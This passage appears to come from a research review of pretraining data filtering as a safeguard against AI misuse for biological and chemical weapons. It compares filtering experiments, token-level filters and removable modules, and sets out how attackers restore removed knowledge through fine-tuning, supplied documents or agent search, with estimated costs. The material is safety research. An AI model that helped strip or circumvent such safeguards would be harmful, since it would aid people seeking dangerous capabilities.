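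On multiple-choice tests, the false texts seemed to slow the models' learning slightly during fine-tuning attacks. On other tests, they were more likely to raise the filtered models' scores than to lower them. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better, and that rewriting each paper separately produced contradictory errors instead of a consistent set of false beliefs.

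A later experiment used the removed text differently and had more success. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data of models with up to a billion parameters. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they added a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest model needed about 2.1 million tokens, compared with 100,000 after filtering alone.

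The second number is surprisingly low, given that 305 million tokens did not fully restore the biology scores in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different models, subjects and tests. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it needs facts to answer questions about viruses. Claims about how much training a filter can withstand therefore mean little unless the reader knows how the researchers measured recovery.

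### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment at Anthropic, which aimed to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each dataset.

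Their headline result is that filtering reduced harmful capability by 33%. On WMDP questions, the unfiltered model got 33.7% right and the filtered model 30.8%, a drop of only 2.9 percentage points. But a model that knows nothing would still get about 25% by guessing, so Chen and colleagues counted only the part of each score above 25%:

- Unfiltered model: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above guessing
- Filtered model: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above guessing
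- Reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 33%

Subtracting the guessing rate is reasonable, but it makes the percentage sensitive to small errors. Each score has a stated uncertainty of 0.4 points. If both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction would be 25% or 41%, depending on which score was too high.

By the same calculation, the weak filter in the EleutherAI experiment removed about half of the above-chance score on multiple choice and 84% on the cloze version. The two experiments covered different subjects and used different models, so the results do not show that one filter was better. Anthropic's unfiltered model also had little dangerous knowledge for filtering to remove.

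The filtered model did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of prose, code, general knowledge and harmless chemistry and biology. Results for mathematics were too noisy for a clear comparison. The experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the claim that filtering can keep knowledge out of a model, but they did not test whether fine-tuning could restore it.

### Why the best classifier did not help

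Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing their classifiers, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version trained without refusals produced the harmful documents by answering WMDP questions, and the ordinary version produced the harmless ones by answering benign science questions.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what to flag, was the best classifier on this test, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines precision, P, and recall, R, as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high.) A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

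Claude was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the researchers scanned everything with the small model and tried adding Claude as a second step. With this two-step filter, the trained model's score on the weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. The small model worked better alone, so they chose it for the final filter. Adding a list of dangerous names and substances did not consistently improve it.

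Chen and colleagues suggest that the real documents were too different from the artificial ones. A language model's answer to an exam question is short and clearly about one topic, whereas a real document may contain one useful detail among pages of harmless chemistry. They also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt and easier to learn from examples. Whatever the reason, a gap of 0.02 on artificial documents did not predict which filter would produce the safer model. Developers can test a filter properly only by training models on its output, which is far more expensive than scoring a classifier.

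### What happens when harmful documents are rare

Test sets with a high proportion of harmful documents also make filters look more precise than they are. Suppose a collection has a million documents, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It removes 950 harmful documents and 9,990 harmless ones, so its precision is below 9%. On a test set with 1,000 documents of each kind, the same filter would remove 950 harmful documents and 10 harmless ones, and its precision would be about 99%.

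The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of overlooking how rare the target is. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measures its effects in a dataset already in use. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-moderation service, accounts for rarity by calculating what the service's precision would be if 1%, 5% or 10% of texts were harmful.

Developers can trade precision against recall by moving the threshold. With the same million documents, the choice might look like this:

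| Threshold | Harmful documents removed | Harmful documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Medium | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| High | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44.5% |

Going from the medium threshold to the low one removes 40 more harmful documents, leaving 10 in the training data instead of 50, but it also removes about 40,000 more harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much more a model can learn from 50 harmful documents than from 10, which the classifier's scores don't measure.

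O'Brien and colleagues chose a very low threshold of 0.0105, so the filter removed even some documents that the classifier rated as very unlikely to be on the target subject. With a threshold of 0.5, it would have removed 2.02% of midtraining documents instead of 4.96%. Anthropic's threshold was 0.939, but its filter was not necessarily more lenient, because scores from different classifiers are not on the same scale.

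The EleutherAI blocklist had 98% recall and 44% precision on a test set where about 36% of documents belonged to the forget domain. Its precision on the real training data was probably much lower. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of all pretraining documents, but when the classifier reviewed those documents with a threshold of 0.5, it flagged only 0.94% of the full set. If the classifier was roughly right, nearly nine in ten of the 34.5 million documents the blocklist removed were harmless.

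Even the two-stage filter made some odd mistakes. It removed an article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. It also removed medical research on hepatitis B and Crohn's disease, which is closer to what the filter was meant to remove but is useful to doctors.

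O'Brien and colleagues concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much, because their models did well on general tests even after so much text was removed from the training data. That is reasonable if a developer has plenty of other text and cares mainly about average ability. But general tests hardly measure the knowledge that filtering is most likely to remove. To check whether the models had kept harmless biology, the researchers used high-school and college questions and left out virology and medical genetics, which overlapped too much with WMDP. A model that lost legitimate knowledge of virology could therefore get a lower WMDP score, which counts as success, without doing worse on the biology questions. Removing only the dangerous passages, instead of whole documents, might reduce this loss.

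### What multiple-choice tests leave out

Both experiments relied on WMDP, which tests whether a model knows certain facts. Causing harm with a pathogen would also require choosing a workable method, solving problems along the way and handling materials in a laboratory. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that differences in scores on WMDP's chemistry questions do not directly establish differences in the ability to misuse chemicals. A low score is also weaker evidence of safety if the developers chose what to filter using papers from the same benchmark, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The filter may have removed what the test covers and left other dangerous knowledge in place.

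The opposite problem is that a filter may remove the most dangerous material without affecting the score. According to OpenAI's *gpt oss*, a safety report on the company's open-weight models, OpenAI screened their pretraining data with the filters for weapons-related material that it had built for GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets by about half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025). Yet the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, got 86.3% on WMDP's biology questions in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), almost the same as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The score doesn't show whether OpenAI's filter was ineffective or targeted only more dangerous information, which WMDP leaves out on purpose.

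Trials with people come closer to measuring the real risk and show how much the type of task matters. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with language models also beat experts who had used only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert results.

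The advantage was much smaller in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading language models with no safety classifiers, and the other half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the other 76. People with language models tended to get further through the steps, and more of them managed to grow cells (69% against 55%), though that difference could have been due to chance.

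Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a substantial benefit from using language models. Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. A similar trial that gave novices either a filtered or an unfiltered version of the same capable model would measure the benefit of filtering much more directly than an exam can.

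## Finer filters, larger models and removable modules

Filters that remove whole documents also discard the harmless parts of those documents, and they miss dangerous sentences in the documents they keep. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a filter that removes individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. They wanted to keep the models from learning medicine while preserving everything else, including the closely related subject of biology.

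### Filtering tokens

Medical text was scattered widely through the training data, a collection of educational web pages. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. A classifier that judged whole documents marked 18% of them as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so removing the documents would also discard the non-medical half. The medical tokens in the remaining documents matter too, because models can learn from fragments. For example, OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some French from short quotations in English pages.

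To label individual tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They applied one to Google's language model Gemma 2 9B and had Anthropic's Claude models describe the features and pick out the medical ones. After they dropped features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. A token next to a medical one needed to activate only one feature, and only weakly, so that the label could cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

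Running Gemma on a whole pretraining collection would cost too much, so Rathi and Radford used these labels to train a much smaller classifier. It uses the words on both sides of a token, which show, for example, whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.89.

Developers can filter a medical token in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads the token, but training ignores how well the model predicted it. Training therefore never makes that token more likely, though the model can use it as context for the words that follow. With removal, a placeholder replaces the token, and training ignores the prediction as well. The model never sees the token, but the surrounding sentences have gaps.

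Rathi and Radford compared token and document filtering by training 521-million-parameter models on data with between 3% and 50% of the tokens removed. When both methods reduced the models' ability in medicine equally, token filtering reduced their ability in biology less.

A later experiment by Glarou and Jaggi gives less support for this advantage. In their largest models, token filtering did more than twice as much damage as document filtering to performance on medical questions, but also to performance on biology questions. However, they did not adjust the two filters to do equal damage to medical performance, so their test is less direct.

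### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by its compute slowdown. This compares the computing used to train the filtered model with the computing an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss, or prediction error, on the forget domain:

compute slowdown = computing for the filtered model / computing for an equally good unfiltered model

At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering slowed the learning of medical text about 30-fold, and token removal slowed it more than 7,000-fold. An unfiltered model could therefore predict that text as well as the token-filtered model with less than 1/7,000 of the computation.

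Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more data, so computing grew with roughly the square of the number of parameters. Converted to model sizes by that rule, the ratios mean that the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model about as well as one with 22 million. Since 22 million is well below the range of sizes they studied, the exact ratio of 7,000 is less certain than the large difference between the methods.

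Both kinds of filtering caused a greater slowdown in larger models. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They showed no noticeable decline on general subjects, although token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. When Rathi and Radford asked one token-filtered model how adults usually get botulism, its answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

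The slowdown measures what a model failed to learn, not how hard it is to teach the model later. Glarou and Jaggi needed about 230,000 tokens of medical papers to undo token filtering in a model with 1.03 billion parameters, and 100,000 to undo document filtering. By this measure, token filtering was only about twice as hard to undo, although the slowdowns Rathi and Radford reported for the two methods differ by a factor of more than 200. Neither amount of text would be much of an obstacle to an attacker.

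Filtering also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford waited until 40% of the way through pretraining to start filtering, it was roughly ten times less effective. This is a reason not to rely on filtering midtraining data alone.

### Labelling errors and refusals

Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels to test how much its accuracy matters. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, and further increases had progressively smaller effects.

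Lowering the filter's threshold made it stricter, which partly made up for its poor accuracy. It removed nearly all the medical text but only part of the rest, and larger models were better able to learn the other subjects from what remained. But stricter filters still worsened performance across the board, so this remedy suits developers with plenty of data and computing power.

Token classifiers also worked well with coarse training labels. The filters were only slightly worse when the classifiers were trained on data that gave every token the label of its sentence or document. This matters for subjects such as weapons, where a sparse autoencoder might not have enough relevant features to label each token.

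A filtered model may still answer medical questions with invented facts, such as false causes for botulism, so it needs to learn to refuse them. Rathi and Radford tested the argument, made by critics of filtering, that a model must know about a subject to recognise requests it should refuse. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

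Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only needs to detect that a question contains unfamiliar words. This would explain why filtered models could distinguish medicine from other subjects but were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all questions in the forget domain, but would find it harder to train it to refuse only the most dangerous ones. The result also may not apply to harmful conduct, because insults and lies mostly use familiar words.

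### Steering knowledge into removable modules

A developer that filters its data could train a second, unfiltered model for trusted users, but each extra version would require another training run. Gradient routing can produce several versions from one run.

After each prediction, the training software calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the error. Normally, any example can change any parameter. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to block some of these changes so that chosen examples mainly affect a chosen part of the network. Deleting that part after training removes much of what the model learned from those examples.

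*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) built on this with a method called GRAM, which adds a small module for each dual-use subject to every layer of a language model. When the model trains on a virology paper, the main network and the virology module make predictions together. Training always updates the module but updates the main network only some of the time, such as half. Updating the main network more often makes the full model better at virology, but it also leaves more virology knowledge in the main network when someone switches the module off.

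On ordinary text, the software sometimes switches on a random module so that the main network learns to work both with and without the modules. After training, the developer can choose which modules to switch on for each user, or delete some before releasing the weights.

### Compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. They first train an unfiltered baseline model and record its loss on each subject as training proceeds. They then fit a curve to these records, from which they can read off S(loss), the number of training steps the baseline needs to reach any given loss:

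compute ratio = S(loss of the model being tested) / S(final loss of the baseline)

Suppose the baseline trains for 100,000 steps. If another model ends with the loss that the baseline reached after 61,000 steps, its compute ratio is 0.61. Ideally, the ratio is at least 1 for subjects the model should learn and 0 for those it should not.

In one experiment, the modules held topics from children's stories. With only the module for alien encounters switched on, the GRAM model had a ratio of 0.99 on stories about aliens and 0.61 on stories about deadlines. A separate model trained on filtered data scored 0.99 and 0.65. Given the opening of a story about a strange whirring sound, the GRAM model continued with an alien when the alien module was on and with tiny robots when it was off.

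Roland and colleagues' compute ratio of 0.61 corresponds to a slowdown of 1.6. The gap between this and Rathi and Radford's 7,000 does not show that one method removes more knowledge than the other, because the two slowdowns were measured differently. A model can predict most of a children's story about deadlines from its general knowledge of English, whereas Rathi and Radford removed non-medical tokens from their medical test. They also compared models of different sizes, while Roland and colleagues compared points within the training of a single model size.

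### Five versions from one training run

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on general text plus small amounts of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They wanted five versions: one with none of the four specialist subjects, and four with one subject each. Data filtering required a separate training run for each version, while GRAM produced all five in one run, with about the same results for a fifth of the computing.

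The researchers achieved the same saving with a simpler method. They trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each subject. GRAM's main advantage was that its modules worked well together, whereas performance generally fell when more than one adapter was active. Four modules that work in any combination allow 16 versions of a model, and producing those versions by filtering would take 16 training runs.

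GRAM had a clearer advantage when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data for models with 400 million parameters. The filter and the adapters had to treat unlabelled virology papers as ordinary text, so the main network learned from them. The filter and adapters had an average compute ratio of 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to remove, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, with a ratio of 0.96 against 0.99.

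Cloud and colleagues call the likely explanation absorption. Once a module has specialised in virology, the model relies heavily on it to predict virology text, so the module also takes on much of what the model learns from unlabelled papers. In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single position in a model's internal activity, but that position also came to represent related words, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

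Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much of the knowledge meant for removable parameters ends up in the rest of the model. They trained a small model on English and Spanish stories and routed the Spanish text they had labelled to parameters that they later deleted. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. From those tokens, the remaining parameters learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% as many.

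In these tests, the researchers chose the unlabelled text at random, so it resembled the labelled text. Real filters are more likely to miss unusual documents, which a module may not absorb as well. But Shilov and colleagues also tested their method on Wikipedia, using an existing classifier with its natural errors. The method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at the same level of performance on other subjects, although it needed about 5% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

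Removable modules partly address the objection that filtering treats a vaccine researcher and a terrorist alike, because a company can switch on the virology module only for people it has vetted. The company still has to decide whom to trust, and anyone who stole the complete weights would get the modules too.

### Whether the results will hold for larger models

Roland and colleagues also tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, each meant to keep virology and lose the other three subjects. As the models grew, the compute ratio on those three subjects fell for both filtering and GRAM, while the ratios on general text and virology stayed high. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on every subject mainly by learning general features of language, which filtering leaves intact. Larger models gain more from specialist text, so they lose more when it is missing.

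The evidence is most limited for the largest models, because the researchers trained each version only once at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, they also changed how they combined gradients without adjusting a related setting, which probably made GRAM's virology result too high. The downward trend on the lost subjects does not depend on that result, and it agrees with Rathi and Radford's findings.

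These two studies strengthen the case for building safety into training data, since filtering would be of little use if it worked only in small models. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has more than 20 times as many parameters as the largest model in either study. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a few that a user supplies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether larger models need more extensive filtering and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data.

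Filters also miss more dangerous text when the training collection is larger. Suppose 0.1% of a collection is dangerous and a filter catches 98% of that. Then 2 million dangerous tokens remain in a collection of 100 billion, and 200 million remain in a collection of 10 trillion. Rathi and Radford's results already include some of this effect, because they trained their larger models on more data with the same classifier. Filtering still became more effective, but nobody has shown that this continues at a hundred times the size.

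Removing useful text may also become more damaging. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri (2026) studies filters that remove low-quality text and argues that developers may do better without them as computing power grows and data becomes scarce. Safety filters have a different purpose, so this argument does not justify keeping instructions for weapons. But it does make precise filters more valuable, because a developer that is short of data loses more by discarding harmless text.

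Both studies may also have had an easier task because they removed broad subjects, such as medicine and cybersecurity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text, and they do not know whether post-training would preserve the separation between modules.

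Labelling could become a problem too. Rathi and Radford identified medical text using models far more capable than the ones they were training. A developer building the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data.

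## How removed knowledge comes back

The case for filtering depends on the premise that nobody can easily restore what a model never learned. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the strong claim that downstream users cannot reactivate a capability the model never had. But an attacker can instead supply the missing knowledge, either by training the model on it, which anyone with the weights can do, or by pasting a relevant document into a chat. How much protection filtering gives depends on how much effort and money these methods take and how well they work.

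### An experiment with protein models

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings by filling in hidden letters. Researchers use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein or to design new proteins. Someone could misuse the same abilities to help design a dangerous virus.

Developers usually release biological models with open weights, and filtering the training data has been their preferred safeguard. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Evo 2 is trained on DNA, and its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Some developers have cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *Pretraining data filtering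 in open-weight biological models* (2026).

ESM3-open's developers found that it was much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and hardly worse on other proteins. They did not measure how easily someone could restore the lost ability. Other researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes excluded from its training data and improved some of its dual-use abilities. They had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not tell how much of the lost ability had come back.

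Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The team, from AISI, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, trained its own versions of ESM-2, an older protein model, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. It trained some versions on all the data and others on filtered data. The broadest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives in other organisms, 4.8% of the collection. Narrower filters removed only the viral proteins, only those from viruses that infect eukaryotes, or only those from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the collection). At the largest size, the team used only the two broadest filters.

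Filtering made the models worse at filling in viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The drop on viral proteins grew with model size, as it had in the language models that Rathi and Radford trained. Maiwald and colleagues also compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but only 0.071 for filtered ones. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23.

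But the loss in performance was very uneven across viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's loss in filling in viral proteins. The unfiltered models had performed best on this family, so their scores had the most room to fall. When the largest model ranked mutations in the family that includes influenza, filtering lowered its score by only 0.018. An average over all viruses can therefore hide that a filter barely lowered performance on a virus of particular concern.

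Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance in models of every size. The table shows how much computing the filtered models needed to match the unfiltered ones at filling in viral proteins. One exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations, and the prices are based on $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100 processor.

| Parameters | Computing to recover | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
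| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–$15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–$79 |

Restoring the largest model's ability to rank mutations took even less computing, at most 7.1 exaFLOPs. At 650 million parameters, recovery on proteins from viruses of particular concern took only about a third of the computing shown in the table, which covers viruses that infect bacteria and unclassified viruses. Recovery made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but not enough to deter anyone who wanted to restore their ability on viral ones.

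Maiwald and colleagues point out that the cost of restoring removed knowledge rises with model size and could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. Between the two largest models it rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and between smaller ones it rose faster. If those rates continued, restoring a model with 300 billion parameters might cost between several thousand and a few tens of thousands of dollars. That would deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group. The estimate extrapolates far beyond a handful of models, and the researchers trained each version only once.

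The tests measured predictions about viral proteins, so the results do not show that a restored model could help anyone cause harm. But they do suggest that filtering resists tampering poorly, which weakens the case for treating it as sufficient reason to release a biological model. The removed sequences are mostly in public databases, and an individual could afford the computing needed to retrain the model on them.

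### Ten times harder and still cheap

The protein results seem to conflict with those from *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter language models and reported that these models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the effect of that filtering would cost less than $100.

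Filtering can make an attack many times more expensive and still leave the price low. Suppose someone can undo a safeguard added after training with 300 steps of fine-tuning, while an attack on a filtered model takes 10,000 steps and costs $50. At the same rate, the 300 steps cost $1.50. The attack on the filtered model is more than 30 times as expensive, but $50 is still very little. The 10,000-step attack also used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the models' original training.

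The estimate may be slightly low. Maiwald and colleagues assume that the 17 hours on two processors that O'Brien and colleagues reported covered all four fine-tuning runs, which puts a single run at about $50. If each run took 17 hours, it would cost about $170. More importantly, the filtered models still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one after all 10,000 steps, so the estimate covers only a partial recovery. Nobody knows what a complete one would cost. It might take several times as much training, or better data, but a small group could still carry out the attack.

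These prices also leave out the work of collecting the data. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on a ready-made collection of scientific papers, which its creators share only with people who register and apply. An attacker without access to it would need to identify and gather the relevant papers. Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers would also lack the skill to fine-tune a language model.

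How hard it is to find the removed material depends on the subject. Protein sequences are labelled by virus, so they are easy to find. Practical advice on laboratory methods is scattered, and some of it has never been written up. Filtering makes an attacker repeat the work of finding the relevant documents among hundreds of millions, but if a developer could scrape a document from the web, an attacker usually can too.

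Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the models or to the most sensitive data. Their results give some support to controlling access to data. When they filtered out only some families of virus, the 650-million-parameter model's performance fell mostly on those families, so restricting data on a few dangerous families might limit what a model can do with them without affecting other research. This would only work for data that is not already widely available.

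### Giving the model the information

An attacker can avoid fine-tuning by putting the missing information in the prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of papers in the forget domain. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory but a non-expert could answer only with the summary. They tested each model with and without the summaries, and the filtered models did well with them.

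This is expected, since filtering removes facts about viruses but leaves the ability to read. The test was easy in one respect, because each model received the passage that contained the answer. A person planning something harmful would have to find the right papers, notice where they conflict, and adapt them to the equipment available. A model with no background in the subject may be worse at these tasks, which the test did not measure.

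The problem is greater for agents, which are language models that use tools such as web search to carry out tasks over many steps. The user of an agent does not need to know which document to supply, because the agent can look for it. O'Brien and colleagues respond that in such cases the model probably adds little, since the person could have used the search engine directly. That seems too optimistic, because in the trial of computer-based biology tasks described earlier, novices with language models did far better than those who had only the internet. It is unclear from the trial how much of that advantage came from facts stored in the models.

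A company that runs its own agent can restrict what the agent finds. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the company could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use biology only when a trusted user is logged in. But anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can connect it to any database or search engine, and can undo circuit breaking by fine-tuning. For open-weight agents with web access, filtering therefore mainly protects information that is hard to find online.

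Protein models may have the same weakness. Some newer ones look up related proteins before making a prediction. Maiwald and colleagues warn that filtering may be less effective on these models, but they did not test any.

### Whether a model can work out what is missing

A model might also infer the missing knowledge from the training data that remains. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) warns that dangerous capabilities can emerge from combinations of seemingly harmless training data. People invented every existing weapon without instructions for it, so a capable enough model could in principle work out how to make one without instructions too.

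In the protein experiment, the models generally had to see proteins from a viral family to become good at that family, and did not readily make up for missing data by learning from other families. But harmless data restored part of the missing ability. The researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins only, and its score for ranking viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral measurements, the same training closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training, so the filtered one stayed behind.

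*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes from the studies so far that, for language models, filtering out whole fields of science or engineering can produce durable safeguards, but filtering out niche topics does not. This may be because a model can infer a missing niche topic from related material. A model that has learned the rest of virology has much less to infer about one virus than a model that has learned no virology.

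How much a model can infer probably depends on the kind of knowledge too. A model may be able to work out from general biology why a method should work, but it is much less likely to work out the result of a particular experiment, such as which of 20 plausible variants survived in the laboratory. Better reasoning would help more with explanations than with experimental results, at least until the model can also run experiments. To test this directly, researchers could train a very capable model on filtered data and then give it plenty of time to reason about the missing subject. The models in these filtering experiments were far too small for such a test.

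### The dispute over leading models

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided that filtering was not the right defence against chemical and biological weapons. Wei acknowledged the main argument for filtering, that a model with no useful knowledge of weapons stays harmless even if someone jailbreaks it or steals its weights.

But when Anthropic removed only information directly related to these weapons, Wei wrote, its models' abilities changed relatively little. Broader filtering had mixed results. More research might have improved them, but Wei thought success would probably require removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering what tools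 return but did not find this reassuring enough. Wei preferred Constitutional Classifiers, which the company can update when a new threat or jailbreak appears.

This can be reconciled with the experiment that Chen and colleagues published at Anthropic in August 2025, though it sounds like a reversal. The drop in that experiment was also small in percentage points, and the models could not search for anything during the test. Anthropic needs to know whether a far more capable model with tools can give someone serious help with a weapon, and a modest drop in remembered facts may make little difference to that.

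Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied that Wei's account left out the details needed to judge it. Wei had not said how thorough the filters were, how much harmless knowledge the models lost, or whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with related harmless ones. In O'Brien's own project, adding general biology data had prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. It was also unclear whether the tests resembled textbook questions or expert tasks, and whether Anthropic had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

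These are fair questions, and without answers, others can't check Wei's statement and have only the word of a well-placed insider. O'Brien's counterexample is also incomplete. O'Brien said that filtering had cut scores on the weapons-related test to nearly random while preserving college-level biology. That was true of the cloze version of the test but not of ordinary multiple choice, and the biology questions left out virology.

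O'Brien also argued that the trade-off depends on who needs the knowledge. If only a small number of scientists need advanced virology, a company could train one filtered model and give it to more than 99% of users. It could then train a copy further on the removed documents and give that to registered biologists. Rathi and Radford likewise expect that a developer could put dual-use material back quite efficiently, without retraining from scratch, while an attacker would still find it expensive.

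Under this proposal, whatever makes it easier for a developer to restore the knowledge also makes it easier for an attacker. The developer's lasting advantages are a clean copy of the removed data, plenty of computing power and skilled staff. The risk matters a great deal for a company that releases the filtered version openly, but hardly at all for one that keeps both versions on its own servers, where outsiders cannot fine-tune either one freely. Removable modules would avoid the extra training but require the same decisions about whom to trust.

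O'Brien has the better case for open-weight models, because Wei's preferred defence is not available for them. Filtering would at least require an attacker to find data and do some training.

Wei has the better case for models that stay on a company's servers, provided the classifiers are always running. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that for 11 months its bioweapon classifiers had not covered exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The gap is not evidence that anyone misused the model, but filtering training data offers some protection against this kind of mistake because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to turn on a classifier.

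A company would not need filtering if its other safeguards perfectly stopped its agents from finding and using dangerous information. Since those safeguards are imperfect, the decision depends on how much useful biology knowledge a model loses through filtering, a figure that neither side has published for a leading model. Wei allowed that the balance might be different for subjects with little beneficial use, such as papers describing how developers test and monitor their models for misbehaviour.

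### What leading developers filter and disclose

Data filtering is now a recognised practice among leading developers, but not all of them commit to it. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, lists it as one of five current safeguards, alongside post-training, monitoring, access control and evaluations before deployment. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum compared the published safety frameworks of its members, which include leading AI companies. All the frameworks mentioned refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers, but only some mentioned data filtering.

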